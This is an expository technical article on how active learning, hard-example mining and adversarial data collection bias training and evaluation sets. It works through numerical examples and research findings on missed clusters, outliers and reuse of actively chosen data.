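# Sampling Bias from Active Learning and Hard-Example Mining

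## What selection does to a training set

Labelling training examples costs money because a person has to examine each one and record the right answer. Dataset builders therefore often choose which examples to label or train on. They pick cases where the current model is unsure or has already been wrong, or they ask other people to invent inputs that will make it fail. The resulting dataset no longer resembles the data the model will be used on. Statisticians call this mismatch sampling bias, or sample selection bias. Economists studied it in surveys, where respondents select themselves, long before machine-learning researchers did. The bias can distort both the model trained on the data and the error rate measured with it.

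### The target population and its risk

Suppose a company runs a chat service and wants a classifier, a program that sorts messages into harmful and benign. The service receives 10,000 messages (the numbers are invented). Of these, 9,000 are plainly benign, 100 are plainly harmful, and 900 are borderline. Of the borderline messages, 180 (20%) are harmful, but nothing in the text the classifier reads distinguishes them from the other 720. Altogether, 280 messages are harmful, or 2.8% of the traffic.

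The target population is the distribution of inputs and labels on which the developers want the model to perform well. Here it is traffic with the make-up just described. Someone has to decide what counts as one member of the population. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes work at the image-sharing company Pinterest, counts views. A post with a million views therefore weighs a million times as much as a post with one view, and a post that nobody saw weighs nothing. Counting posts would define a different population and give a different rate of violations.

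The pool is the set of unlabelled examples from which the developers choose some for labelling. In the chat service, the pool is the 10,000 messages before anyone has reviewed them.

A loss is a score for one prediction, and the simplest is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Risk is the model's average loss over the target population, *r* = E[*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*))], where *x* is the input, *y* the true label, *f*(*x*) the model's prediction and *L* the loss. A classifier that flags only the plainly harmful messages misses the 180 harmful borderline ones and makes no other mistake, so its risk is 1.8%.

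Nobody can compute the risk directly, because most of the labels are missing. Developers instead use the average loss over the *M* labelled examples, (1/*M*) × (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₘ). They adjust the model to make this average small, and they report the same kind of average as its error rate. This is sound with random sampling because every message has the same chance of entering the labelled set, so each group appears, on average, in its true proportion. A random sample of 400 messages would contain about 36 borderline ones, of which about 7 would be harmful, and the classifier's expected error rate on the sample would be 1.8%, which matches its true rate. The estimate from any single sample will be off by chance, but these errors average out to zero across samples and tend to shrink as more labels are collected.

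*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives two conditions for an unbiased estimate of a model's risk. The examples must be independent draws from the population, and they must be independent of the model being evaluated. Evaluating a model on its own training examples breaks the second condition and produces what the paper calls overfitting bias. The model looks better on those examples than on fresh ones, even if they were a random sample. Developers deal with this by holding some examples back for testing. Choosing examples non-randomly breaks the first condition and produces a separate statistical bias. This skews the risk estimate for any model, including one that was never trained on the data, and held-out examples don't help if developers chose them in the same way.

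### How people choose examples

In active learning, the current model determines which examples get labelled next. The best-known form is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) named in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. A rough initial classifier scores every example in the pool. A person labels the few whose estimated probability of belonging to the class is nearest 50%, the classifier is retrained on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats until the person stops. People use uncertainty sampling because labelling an example the model already classifies with confidence probably won't change the model.

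Hard-example mining picks or emphasises already-labelled examples on which the model has a high loss. It is meant for datasets with too many easy examples. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, note that a program searching photographs for objects may face as many as 100,000 patches of background for every object. Their method sorts the candidate regions of an image by current loss and trains on those with the highest loss. The idea dates back at least to the mid-1990s, when designers of face detectors collected false alarms and used them for further training.

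Lewis and Gale note that uncertainty sampling resembles training on misclassified examples, except that without labels, the classifier's own scores have to be used to guess where the mistakes are. This difference matters a good deal because selecting examples by their loss makes the selection depend on their labels, which a guess made without labels cannot do.

In adversarial writing, people compose new inputs to make a model fail, rather than selecting them from a pool. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform for collecting such inputs, gives two reasons for this approach. Models soon reach top scores on fixed tests while still failing on simple challenge examples, and the worst case matters more than the average one for a critical system. Red-teaming applies the same idea to safety by deliberately searching for inputs that make a model behave badly.

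### Three distortions

Suppose the chat company can afford 400 labels. Its developers can sort messages into the three rough groups automatically, and they use most of the labels on messages whose answer is in doubt.

| Group | Messages in the population | Harmful | Messages in the labelled set | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly benign | 9,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Borderline | 900 | 180 | 300 | 60 |
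| Plainly harmful | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| All | 10,000 | 280 (2.8%) | 400 | 110 (27.5%) |

Harmful messages are about ten times as common in the labelled set as in the traffic. How much trouble this causes depends on what determined which messages were labelled. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) gives each example a variable *s* that is 1 if the example enters the sample and 0 if it does not, and asks what *s* depends on.

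**Choosing by input.** In the table, *s* depends only on the group a message falls into. The developers picked messages at random within each group, so selection did not change the chance of each label given the input. For example, 20% of borderline messages are harmful in both the labelled set and the population. Selection did change the mix of inputs, because borderline messages are 9% of the traffic but 75% of the labelled set. As a result, the classifier that flags only plain harm appears to have an error rate of 15% (60 mistakes in 400) when its risk is 1.8%. Since the developers know the selection probability for each group, they can restore the true mix with importance weights, which count each example in inverse proportion to that probability.

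Uncertainty sampling also belongs here, because the choice of the next example depends on the pool and the labels already collected, but not on the candidate's unseen label.

However, as Zadrozny illustrates with medicine, a model must take as input everything that influenced the selection. If doctors decide who receives a treatment, a model of its side effects needs every fact they went by, even those with no direct bearing on side effects. In the chat service, if reviewers favoured borderline messages from senders with past complaints, and the classifier reads only the text, 40% of the labelled borderline messages might be harmful. The selection would then depend on the label through the senders' complaint history.

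If selection leaves the chance of each label for a given input unchanged, the mix of inputs matters little to the training of some models. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the 2009 volume from Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a model that has captured that relationship needs no revision. The mix matters more for models too simple to capture the relationship. When a straight line has to approximate a curve, the best line depends on where most of the training points lie, which selection changes.

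Zadrozny tested several learning methods on a standard dataset, making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample and then measuring errors on an unaltered test set. For logistic regression, which models the chance of the label directly, the extra error from biased data shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, which treats input features as independent within each class, the error rate rose as more biased examples were added. The argument behind the logistic regression result assumes that every kind of input has some chance of selection and that the logistic curve is the right shape, the same kind of assumption that Storkey's straight line violates.

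**Choosing by class.** Here *s* depends only on the label. Developers do this deliberately when a class is rare, keeping every example of it and discarding most of the common class. The chat company, given labels for all its traffic, might keep all 280 harmful messages and a random 280 of the 9,720 benign ones. The new set still represents each class accurately, so 64% of the harmful messages are borderline, as before. But harmful messages now make up half the set instead of 2.8%, and their share also rises within groups such as borderline messages. The new set contains 180 harmful borderline messages and about 21 benign ones, so a borderline message appears to have a 90% chance of being harmful when the true figure is 20%. This distortion is among the easier ones to reverse if the developers know the true class proportions.

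**Choosing by loss or outcome.** Here *s* depends on both the input and the label, usually because a model's mistakes determine which examples are chosen. Suppose the company's existing classifier passes every borderline message as benign, and the developers collect its errors for retraining. They get 180 borderline messages, all harmful. If the classifier had flagged every borderline message instead, they would have collected the other 720, all benign. The same borderline traffic would therefore look entirely harmful or entirely benign in the training set, depending on which way the old classifier erred.

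This can happen even when the old classifier is accurate. Suppose it gives every borderline message a 20% chance of being harmful, and 20% of them are in fact harmful. Under the usual logarithmic loss (minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label), each harmful borderline message has a loss of 1.61 and each benign one a loss of 0.22. A rule that keeps the highest losses therefore keeps the harmful messages, and further training on them pushes the estimate above the correct 20%. Zadrozny concludes that when selection depends on both input and label, nobody can learn the relation between the two from the sample without extra information about what controlled the selection. In the statistics of missing data, selection by input alone corresponds to data "missing at random", and selection by input and label together corresponds to data "not missing at random".

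Adversarial writing can select examples entirely by a model's errors. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid writers received a short passage and a target label. They tried to write a sentence that stood in the required relation to the passage (following from it, contradicting it, or neither) but that a model would misclassify. Other people then checked the labels. The test data kept only verified successes, while the training data also kept attempts that had failed to fool the model, which dilutes the selection. The first round targeted a single model, which had scored 91.3% on an older test of the same skill. It necessarily scored zero on the new test, which contained only sentences it had misclassified, so that score does not estimate how often the model errs on any population of sentences. Importance weights cannot correct for this selection, because sentences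 written for the task were never in a pool and have no selection probability.

### What selection buys

Random labelling is still not the better policy. About 360 of 400 randomly chosen messages from the chat service would be plainly benign, so 90% of the budget would go on cases that were never in doubt. The developers would find about 11 harmful messages instead of 110. They would also have a less precise estimate of the share of borderline messages that are harmful, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points from 36 borderline labels, compared with about 2 from 300.

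Random sampling can miss rarer classes entirely. Lewis and Gale consider a topic that accounts for one text in 1,000. With a budget of 500 labels, a random sample would usually contain only negative examples. In their trials on news headlines, uncertainty sampling needed as little as one five-hundredth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same quality of classifier. A skewed sample can still give an unbiased estimate. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues favour content with high risk scores, which makes violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, and then use the recorded selection probabilities to correct for the skew.

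Results are mixed on whether selection helps when the resulting bias is not corrected. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, regard sampling bias as the most fundamental difficulty of active learning, because each round of label queries moves the training set further from the population. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, studied classes that make up about 1% of a collection, where 1,000 random labels yield about ten positive examples. Finding the first positives by any method other than random sampling introduces its own bias, which is often hard to foresee. The seemingly precise search term "birth control", for instance, returns news about contraception that is heavily skewed towards Catholic perspectives.

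As a control, they gave each method a starting set free of that bias and let it choose 1,000 more examples to label. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the class that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. On news articles, uncertainty sampling reached 0.69 and random sampling 0.52. On hate speech against religious groups, a much harder class to identify, uncertainty sampling reached 0.05 and random sampling 0.13.

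## How uncertainty sampling can settle on the wrong classifier

Uncertainty sampling requests labels where the current classifier is unsure. It does not sample regions where the classifier is confident, even if the classifier is wrong there. If the starting labels miss such a region, later rounds may never correct the mistake, even with many more labels.

### The loop as a search

According to Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* (2011), most active-learning methods start by labeling a few examples drawn at random. They then repeatedly label the example closest to the current classifier's decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. Only the initial examples are a fair sample of the population, because the boundary at each step determines which example is labeled next.

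The simplest example is a threshold on a line, which predicts + for every point at or above some value *w* and − for every point below it. If some threshold classifies every example correctly, the true labels form a run of −'s followed by a run of +'s. Binary search can then find the switch, with each label ruling out about half of the remaining candidates. Reducing the error to ε takes roughly 1/ε labels with random sampling and about log₂(1/ε) with binary search. Dasgupta gives the example of a problem that takes a million random labels but only about 20 well-chosen ones.

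This saving relies on inferring labels. If a perfect threshold exists and the point at 60 is a +, every point above 60 must also be a +, so nobody has to label those points. If no threshold is perfect, the inference can be wrong, and nothing in the loop checks it.

### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta and Hsu built a small example in which it fails. The data lie in four groups along a line, here called A, B, C and D from left to right, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the population. The learner must fit a threshold. The shares and total errors in the table are Dasgupta and Hsu's, but the positions are invented to make the steps easier to follow.

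| Group | Share of data | Position | True labels | Error with threshold at 50 | Error with threshold at 30.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0 to 30 | all − | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 31 to 33 | all + | 5% | 0 |
| C | 5% | 40 to 60 | − below 50, + above | 0 | 2.5% |
| D | 45% | 70 to 100 | all + | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | | 5% | 2.5% |

No threshold is perfect, because the labels switch from − to + at 30.5, back to − between B and C, and to + again at 50. The best threshold is between A and B. It classifies B correctly but misclassifies the left half of C, for an error rate of 2.5%.

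The loop starts with a handful of random labels, which may well all come from A and D, since those two groups hold 90% of the data. If the highest − among them is at 26 and the lowest + is at 76, the learner puts its threshold halfway between, at 51, which falls inside C. The nearest unlabelled point is also in C, and its label is +.

The threshold moves to 38.5, halfway between 26 and 51. This is the closest the loop comes to exposing its mistake, but the nearest point in C, at 40, is 1.5 away, while the nearest in B, at 33, is 5.5 away. The query goes to C, and the label is −. From then on, the threshold and the point nearest to it always lie between 40 and 51, and every query falls in C. The next thresholds, 45.5, 48.25, 49.6 and 50.3, close in on 50.

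The learner never requests labels for points in B. B lies well below the threshold, so the classifier confidently labels all of it −, but all of it is +. The final error is 5%, although 2.5% was achievable. This problem can't be detected from the labels collected so far, because a threshold at 50 fits all of them and the training error is therefore zero.

This learning procedure is not consistent, meaning that even with unlimited labels it does not reach the best model in its class. This holds when the labelled fraction stays fixed while the pool grows, which is how Farquhar and colleagues state the general problem. If that fraction is 4%, C never runs out, however large the pool and however many labels the developers buy. A small fraction is realistic because people use active learning when they can afford to label only a small part of the pool. If they kept labelling a finite pool, C would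 eventually run out. With 10,000 examples, C holds 500, and after labelling all of them the loop would turn to B, the next nearest group. It would then need about 250 labels from B to outweigh the 250 −'s from C, so the threshold would move after about 750 labels.

A single starting label from B would usually have prevented this. With a + at 32 among the first labels, the threshold starts between A and B and stays there. The result therefore depends a good deal on which points are drawn in the random start. Ten random labels miss a given 5% group with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 random labels, which is manageable. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, it takes about 3,000, which uses up much of the labeling that active learning was supposed to save. Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse with many input features than on a line,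 since there are more regions where such a group could go unsampled.

### Missed clusters in text

Text classifiers have many input features, and a topic can consist of several clusters of documents that share little vocabulary. A classifier that has seen only some of these clusters may confidently reject the rest. This is called the missed cluster effect, a name that comes from research on sorting news. According to the literature review in *DEUCE* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen first recognised the effect in text classification in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006).

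The same three researchers measured the effect in a follow-up, *Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (2007). In a large collection of Reuters news stories, about a third of the relevant documents were in missed clusters after 100 iterations of active learning. For the category GVIO, a classifier trained on all the labelled examples found 77% of the relevant documents (its recall), while uncertainty sampling had reached a recall of 54% after 200 iterations.

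Its precision, the share of flagged documents that really were relevant, was 83%. Someone reading the flagged stories would therefore have found mostly correct decisions and no sign of the relevant stories that had been missed. This was typical of the 43 categories tested, several of which combined a precision above 80% with a recall below 25%. The year before, Schütze and colleagues had concluded that the bias of an actively chosen training set makes it hard to tell whether a class has been learned at all. Their evidence suggested that no general and efficient method could both reduce the bias and identify the classes that had been learned, although they described some situations in which active learning can succeed.

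In the four-group example, the missed cluster stays missed forever, but real text doesn't divide so neatly into groups. Tomanek, Laws and colleagues (2009), in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning*, studied programs that pick out names in text. To create a bad case, they mixed news sentences that mention people with biomedical sentences that mention cancers. No sentence contained both, and words in cancer mentions outnumbered words in people's names by about nine to one. They then started the loop from 20 sentences that mentioned neither.

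In this experiment, the program learned to recognise cancers but not people. This lasted for more than 4,000 words when it chose single words for labelling, and for almost 30,000 when it chose whole sentences. Then it came across some people's names and learned the class quickly. A developer whose budget ran out earlier would have had a program that did well on cancers and had learned nothing about people.

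In two more ordinary collections, 26% and 31% of the sentences that mentioned the more common class also mentioned the rarer one, so labelling whole sentences brings in examples of the rarer class by accident. Tomanek and colleagues also expect the effect to be milder when the missed class resembles a known one, because the classifier is more likely to be uncertain about it. They expect it to be worse when the missed class is very rare.

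These experiments used older classifiers. Modern language models are pretrained on large amounts of text, which might help them recognise a missed cluster as similar to the examples they have seen. Silcock and Löwe tested this in 2026 by repeating their hate speech trial with a small pretrained model and a biased starting set, in which all 50 positive examples targeted Muslims. The starting set omitted seven other target categories, which together made up more than half of the class, so active learning had to find them.

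| Method | Recall on the omitted groups | Recall on hate speech against Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% |
| Random sampling | 17% | 49% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% |

Uncertainty sampling failed even though it found 69 more positive examples, where random sampling would be expected to find about ten. Most of the 69 came from groups already represented in the starting data. Only 39% came from the omitted groups, which made up 64% of the positives still in the pool.

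Discriminative active learning does not use the classifier's confidence. It trains a second model to distinguish labelled examples from unlabelled ones, and picks those that the second model most confidently classifies as unlabelled. Of the 101 positives it found, 94 came from the omitted groups. Core-Set, which picks the examples farthest from anything already labelled, also doesn't use the classifier's probabilities, but it recovered no more of the omitted groups than random sampling did, so ignoring confidence is not enough by itself. Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference between the two methods. All the classifiers performed poorly on this task, with a precision below 20%.

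The effect disappeared on news articles. The target class was world news and sport combined, and the starting set contained only world news, yet every active method found between 86% and 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier separated this class so well that it needed only a few sports articles to learn from. Two datasets are too few to establish when a missed group will stay missed, but the hate speech result shows that pretraining does not always prevent the problem.

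One response is to choose the starting set more carefully. Schütze and his co-authors recommended using more knowledge about the subject, and Guo and colleagues try to extract such knowledge from a pretrained language model. Before any labelling, their method uses the model's predictions to assemble a starting set that varies in both its text and its probable classes. This can help only with groups that the language model can tell apart.

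### When the bias is harmless

David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, which proposes Bayesian measures of how informative a new example would be, makes a respectable argument that active selection needs no correction. The argument relies on the likelihood principle, under which the evidence a dataset provides about a hypothesis depends only on how probable the hypothesis makes the observed data, so data that could have been collected but weren't are irrelevant.

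The algebra is short. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and let *q* be the probability that the selection rule picks example *xᵢ*, given the pool and the labels seen so far. Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ᵢ p(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, θ) × *q*(*xᵢ* | pool, earlier labels).

The selection rule can depend on the pool and on earlier labels, but not on the true θ. The factor *q* is therefore the same for every value of θ and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. This leaves the same formula as if the examples had been drawn at random. The argument applies to uncertainty sampling, which chooses examples by their inputs, but not to mining examples by their loss.

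The argument is valid, but it assumes that the model class contains the truth. If one of the thresholds were the truth, labels from any part of the line would be evidence about it, however oddly those places were selected. In the four-group example none of the thresholds is the truth, so the learner can only choose the least bad one, which depends on where the labels come from. It is 50 for labels concentrated in C and 30.5 for the whole population. A Bayesian who assumed a threshold with some random labelling noise would update correctly on the labels from C and become more and more certain of 50.

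MacKay acknowledges in the abstract that all the proposed criteria assume a correct hypothesis space, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". It is a weakness for most practical models. For example, a linear classifier on word counts assumes a linear boundary between harmful and benign messages, but the true boundary is almost certainly not linear.

A more flexible model class would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the learner could switch its prediction three times along the line, which is enough to classify all four groups perfectly. One switch at 50 still fits every label the loop has collected, so a learner that prefers the simplest fit will settle on it, and uncertainty sampling will again pass over B. Tomanek and colleagues describe the same failure for a classifier that can learn several boundaries. Even when the model class contains the right classifier, selection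 by input is harmless only if the selected inputs are enough to identify that classifier. Labels near the switch are enough for a threshold, but a model that can switch three times needs some labels from every group.

*Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that a version of uncertainty sampling, with a sampling scheme designed for the purpose, reaches the optimal predictor for linear models. The proof leaves more general kinds of label noise to future work. The four-group example shows only that the plain loop, which always takes the point nearest the boundary, has no such guarantee.

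### Keeping every plausible classifier

The plain loop goes wrong because it relies on the confidence of one classifier. After the starting labels in A and D, any threshold between 26 and 76 fits equally well. The learner picks 51 and then assigns high confidence to its predictions in B, although a threshold of 30 would fit the same labels and predict the opposite there.

Dasgupta describes an algorithm that avoids this by keeping every classifier whose error so far is close to the lowest. When a new example arrives, the algorithm requests its label if the remaining classifiers disagree about it. If they all agree, it assigns the label they agree on. A person therefore labels the examples from B, because the remaining classifiers include thresholds on both sides of B.

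The filled-in labels will sometimes be wrong, but every surviving classifier agrees with them, so a wrong label shifts the measured error of all the survivors by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. Every example ends up with a label, either queried or filled in, so the mix of inputs stays that of the population.

The price is caution. The rule for discarding classifiers has to be loose enough to keep the best one, and the known mathematical bounds are often so loose that the algorithm requests far too many labels. Dasgupta tried it on artificial data with an ideal rule that nobody could apply in practice. It then needed 50 labels to reach an accuracy that took random sampling about 500. Even so, it offered no advantage until the error had fallen to about 8%, and the best possible error was 5%. (Weighting the selected examples is another way to restore consistency.)

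### Sampling within clusters

Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy begins by using an ordinary clustering program to arrange the whole unlabelled pool in a tree, before requesting any labels. The root is one cluster containing the whole pool, each cluster above the leaves splits into two smaller ones, and the leaves are single examples. Dasgupta and Hsu hope that the tree contains some fairly large clusters whose members nearly all share a label.

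The learner starts at the root of the tree and works down. At each step it chooses a cluster and labels a member drawn at random. The labels are therefore a random sample of the cluster, and the proportion of each label in the sample estimates its proportion in the cluster, up to sampling error. When a cluster splits, its existing labels remain usable, because a random draw from the whole cluster is also a random draw from whichever part it falls in. The tree must be fixed in advance, because a learner that could redraw clusters after seeing the labels could make the clusters look purer than they are.

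For each cluster, the algorithm keeps a confidence interval on the share of each label. In a simplified form, if a share *p* of *n* labels are −, the true share lies within about 1/*n* + √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. If all 20 labels are −, the interval runs from 95% to 100%, but if only 12 of the 20 are −, it widens to about 44% to 76%.

The learner uses these intervals to decide where to sample next and when to split a cluster. The chance of choosing a cluster is proportional to its size multiplied by the highest error rate that its interval allows. A large cluster that might still be mixed therefore gets many queries, and one that looks pure gets few but still some, a safeguard that uncertainty sampling lacks. A cluster can be split once the learner has enough labels to choose a reasonable majority label for it. With two classes, in the version that Dasgupta and Hsu tested, this means the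 lower end of the interval for that label is above one third. The learner then splits the cluster if labelling its parts separately gives a lower estimated error than using one label for the whole.

In the four-group example, suppose the first split puts A and B in one cluster and C and D in the other. One in ten members of the left-hand cluster belongs to B, so random draws from that cluster will soon turn up some +'s, however far B is from any boundary, and the cluster will split into A and B. When the budget runs out, every example in the pool receives the majority label of its cluster, and the developers can train any classifier on the labelled pool. Because this pool contains A, B, C and D in their true proportions, a threshold trained on it would settle between A and B.

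The guarantee covers a plain version of the method that samples clusters in proportion to their size. Suppose that some set of clusters in the tree covers the whole pool, and that giving each cluster its majority label would mislabel 1% of the examples. Even without knowing which clusters these are, the learner will, with high probability, label the pool with at most 4% error after requesting a number of labels roughly proportional to the number of clusters in the set. The method helps little if the tree has no small set of clusters whose examples mostly share a label.

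The version that favours mixed clusters usually does better, but Dasgupta and Hsu give a case in which it does worse than random sampling. In their example, there are two clusters, each with half of the data. The minority label makes up 5% of one cluster and 50% of the other, so the method sends ten times as many queries to the evenly mixed cluster. More labels cannot improve that cluster, because however finely it is divided, each part is still half + and half −. The chat service's borderline messages are a milder case, since nothing in their text separates the harmful ones from the rest. The nearly pure cluster would divide perfectly if it had enough labels, but it gets only about 10 out of 110 queries, whereas random sampling would have given it 55.

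The damage is limited. The overall error is 27.5% before the useful split and 25% after it, so the method is slow to make a 2.5-point improvement, and the error is high even afterwards. Dasgupta and Hsu show that the damage is limited in general. Either the method samples the improvable clusters at least half as often as random sampling would, or its current error is already at most about twice the best available, apart from sampling error.

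In their experiments, cluster sampling had its clearest advantage when the aim was to find at least one example of every class. In a dataset of 43,500 examples in seven classes, the smallest of which had only about six members, random sampling needed more than 8,000 labels to do this, and cluster sampling needed 880.

Results for ordinary accuracy were more mixed. On images of handwritten digits, both cluster sampling and uncertainty sampling beat random sampling, but uncertainty sampling did best after about 2,000 labels. At one point its error appeared to fall below that of a classifier trained on every label in the pool, which Dasgupta and Hsu attributed to "fortunate sampling bias". On newsgroup posts, clustering by raw word counts produced poor trees, and Dasgupta and Hsu had to try several other ways of representing the text before the clusters matched the labels well enough to be useful.

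## Outliers and reuse of actively chosen data

The missed-cluster problem comes from examples that uncertainty sampling leaves out. Later experiments with neural networks found that uncertainty sampling also picked many examples the model could not learn from, and that the finished dataset was sometimes worse than a randomly chosen one for training a different model.

### Questions a model cannot learn to answer

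In *Mind Your Outliers!* (2021), Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues studied visual question answering, in which a model receives a photograph and a question about it and picks an answer from a fixed list. They tested eight active-learning methods on five models, from logistic regression to LXMERT, a network pretrained on images paired with text. Two of the four datasets were large, with 400,000 questions (VQA-2) and 900,000 (GQA). Each of the other two had 4,000 to 5,000 questions about food or sports and only 20 possible answers, to test whether active learning was failing because the list of answers was too long. Each run began with labels for 5% to 50% of the pool, and each round added another 10%.

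No active learning method reliably beat random selection on any of the datasets. On the sports questions, choosing the examples the model was least confident about helped one model slightly, but LXMERT did worse with active selection than with random selection. After a model had trained on half of VQA-2, labels for the other 200,000 questions improved its accuracy by only 2%, which hints that the problem lay in the data.

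To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole labelled pool and recorded the probability it gave to each correct answer after every pass through the data. They plotted each question by the average of these probabilities and how much they varied, in a diagram called a Dataset Map. For 25% to 30% of the questions, both the average and the variation were low, meaning the model gave the correct answer a low probability throughout training.

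These datasets had too few labelling errors to explain this pattern. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of the questions, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the photograph ("What is the first word on the black car?") or outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol. In GQA, they were ambiguous or needed several steps of reasoning. The researchers call such examples collective outliers, meaning that they differ from the rest of the data as a group, even if no single one looks odd.

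At first, the active methods drew heavily on questions whose correct answer had an average probability below 25%. They turned to easier questions only when the hard ones ran low. Random selection took hard and easy questions in proportion to their numbers.

A classifier's confidence score is low both when it has seen too few similar examples and when it cannot work out the answer from its input. More labels would fix only the first problem. In the chat service, for example, a classifier may have correctly learned after 300 labels that 20% of borderline messages are harmful. Uncertainty sampling will keep selecting these messages for labeling because 20% is still the estimate nearest 50% in the pool.

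BALD also chose collective outliers in these experiments. It compares the predictions of a single network with different parts switched off at random, and those predictions varied a good deal for the outliers. Methods based on disagreement, such as BALD, ought to avoid these examples, because models that have all learned the 20% rate will make similar predictions. Core-Set chose the outliers because they looked unlike anything already labelled. The model then failed to learn a useful representation of them, so they still looked unusual and Core-Set kept choosing them.

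As a check, Karamcheti and colleagues removed the questions with the lowest product of average probability and variation, then reran the experiments. Removing 10% of the pool helped active learning a little, and removing 25% helped more. After they removed half, active selection was two to three times as efficient as random selection. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused much of active learning's poor performance, though removing half of the pool also removes many other questions. Removing outliers this way is not a remedy, because the researchers needed a label for every question to decide which ones to remove. According to *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023), Snijders and colleagues found the same pattern in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Uncertainty-based methods overtook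 random selection once the hard-to-learn examples were removed.

### Training a second model on the first one's choices

Whether an example can be learned depends on the model. Questions about text in photographs did not help models that could not read the text, but they might help a later model that can. This matters because labels are expensive and developers often keep a dataset long after they have replaced the model used to select it.

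Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested how a replacement model, which they call the successor model, performs when trained on data selected using a different model. They used four text-classification datasets: film reviews, product reviews, questions sorted by topic, and sentences sorted into subjective and objective. The models were a linear support vector machine (SVM) using word counts and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM. They used each model to select training data for itself and for the other two. The selection methods were uncertainty sampling, BALD and query by committee, which picks the texts on which ten versions of a model disagree most. They averaged ten runs and compared each result with training on the same number of randomly chosen texts, with 10% and then 20% of the pool labelled.

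Active learning beat random selection in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%) when a model trained on data it had chosen itself, but in only 48 of 128 (37.5%) when it trained on data another model had chosen.

Many of the differences were small. With 20% of the film reviews labelled, the LSTM classified 67.2% of test sentences correctly after training on random data, 67.0% after training on its own choices, 65.8% with the CNN's choices and 65.1% with the SVM's. The worst case was the set of product reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs. A CNN trained on that set scored 65.2%, compared with 74.1% after training on random data and about 64% for always guessing the larger class. Even the LSTM scored lower after training on that set (65.4%) than after training on random data (68.0%).

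A dataset chosen to cover examples one model was unsure about has few labels for examples that model was confident about, including those it got wrong. Suppose the chat company's first classifier looks for hostile words and confidently passes everything else. Uncertainty sampling would then collect messages with mildly hostile wording and very few polite threats. A later language model might be able to recognise polite threats, but it would have few examples of them to learn from in this dataset.

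Results were better for finding names in text, where active selection consistently beat random selection, even when one model chose the data and another was trained on it. With 10% of the pool labelled on the OntoNotes collection, an older statistical model had an F1 score of 73.8 when trained on random data, 75.5 on data it chose itself and 75.4 on data chosen by a neural network. This may be because annotators label every word of a chosen sentence, including many words that had nothing to do with its selection.

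### Evidence that the bias can be useful

Prabhu, Dognin and Singh (2019), in *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification*, found little harmful bias in a much larger study. They ran 2,304 experiments on eight text datasets of 120,000 to 3.6 million examples. Their main model was FastText, a fast neural classifier that they treat as representative of deep learning. Over 39 rounds, they selected the texts for which the model's predictions were least certain, until they had labels for about 10% to 20% of each dataset.

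The classes in the final samples were nearly balanced, as in the full data. The starting labels had little effect on which examples were chosen. Runs with different random starts shared 43% to 80% of their chosen examples, depending on the dataset, compared with less than 4% expected by chance. Runs with the same start overlapped only slightly more.

Prabhu and colleagues also trained an SVM on the full data and looked at its support vectors, the examples that determine where its boundary lies. On one dataset, FastText had selected 86% of them, compared with 10% for random sampling. The gap was smallest on a collection of news articles, at 45% and 21%. The sample was therefore biased, but towards examples that also determined the boundary of a different kind of classifier. A larger network, ULMFiT, reached state-of-the-art accuracy when trained on samples a fifth to a fortieth the size of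 the full datasets.

Naive Bayes did not do as well. On one dataset, the examples it selected were worse than random ones regardless of the number of rounds, and on some datasets its sample depended heavily on the starting labels.

This is good evidence that uncertainty sampling can work with neural classifiers when all the classes are common and thousands of examples can be labeled. It is much weaker evidence about rare groups, because the classes were equally common and the study explicitly excluded settings in which new kinds of example appear over time. A classifier that got every member of a 1% group wrong would lose only one percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to overlook in an average.

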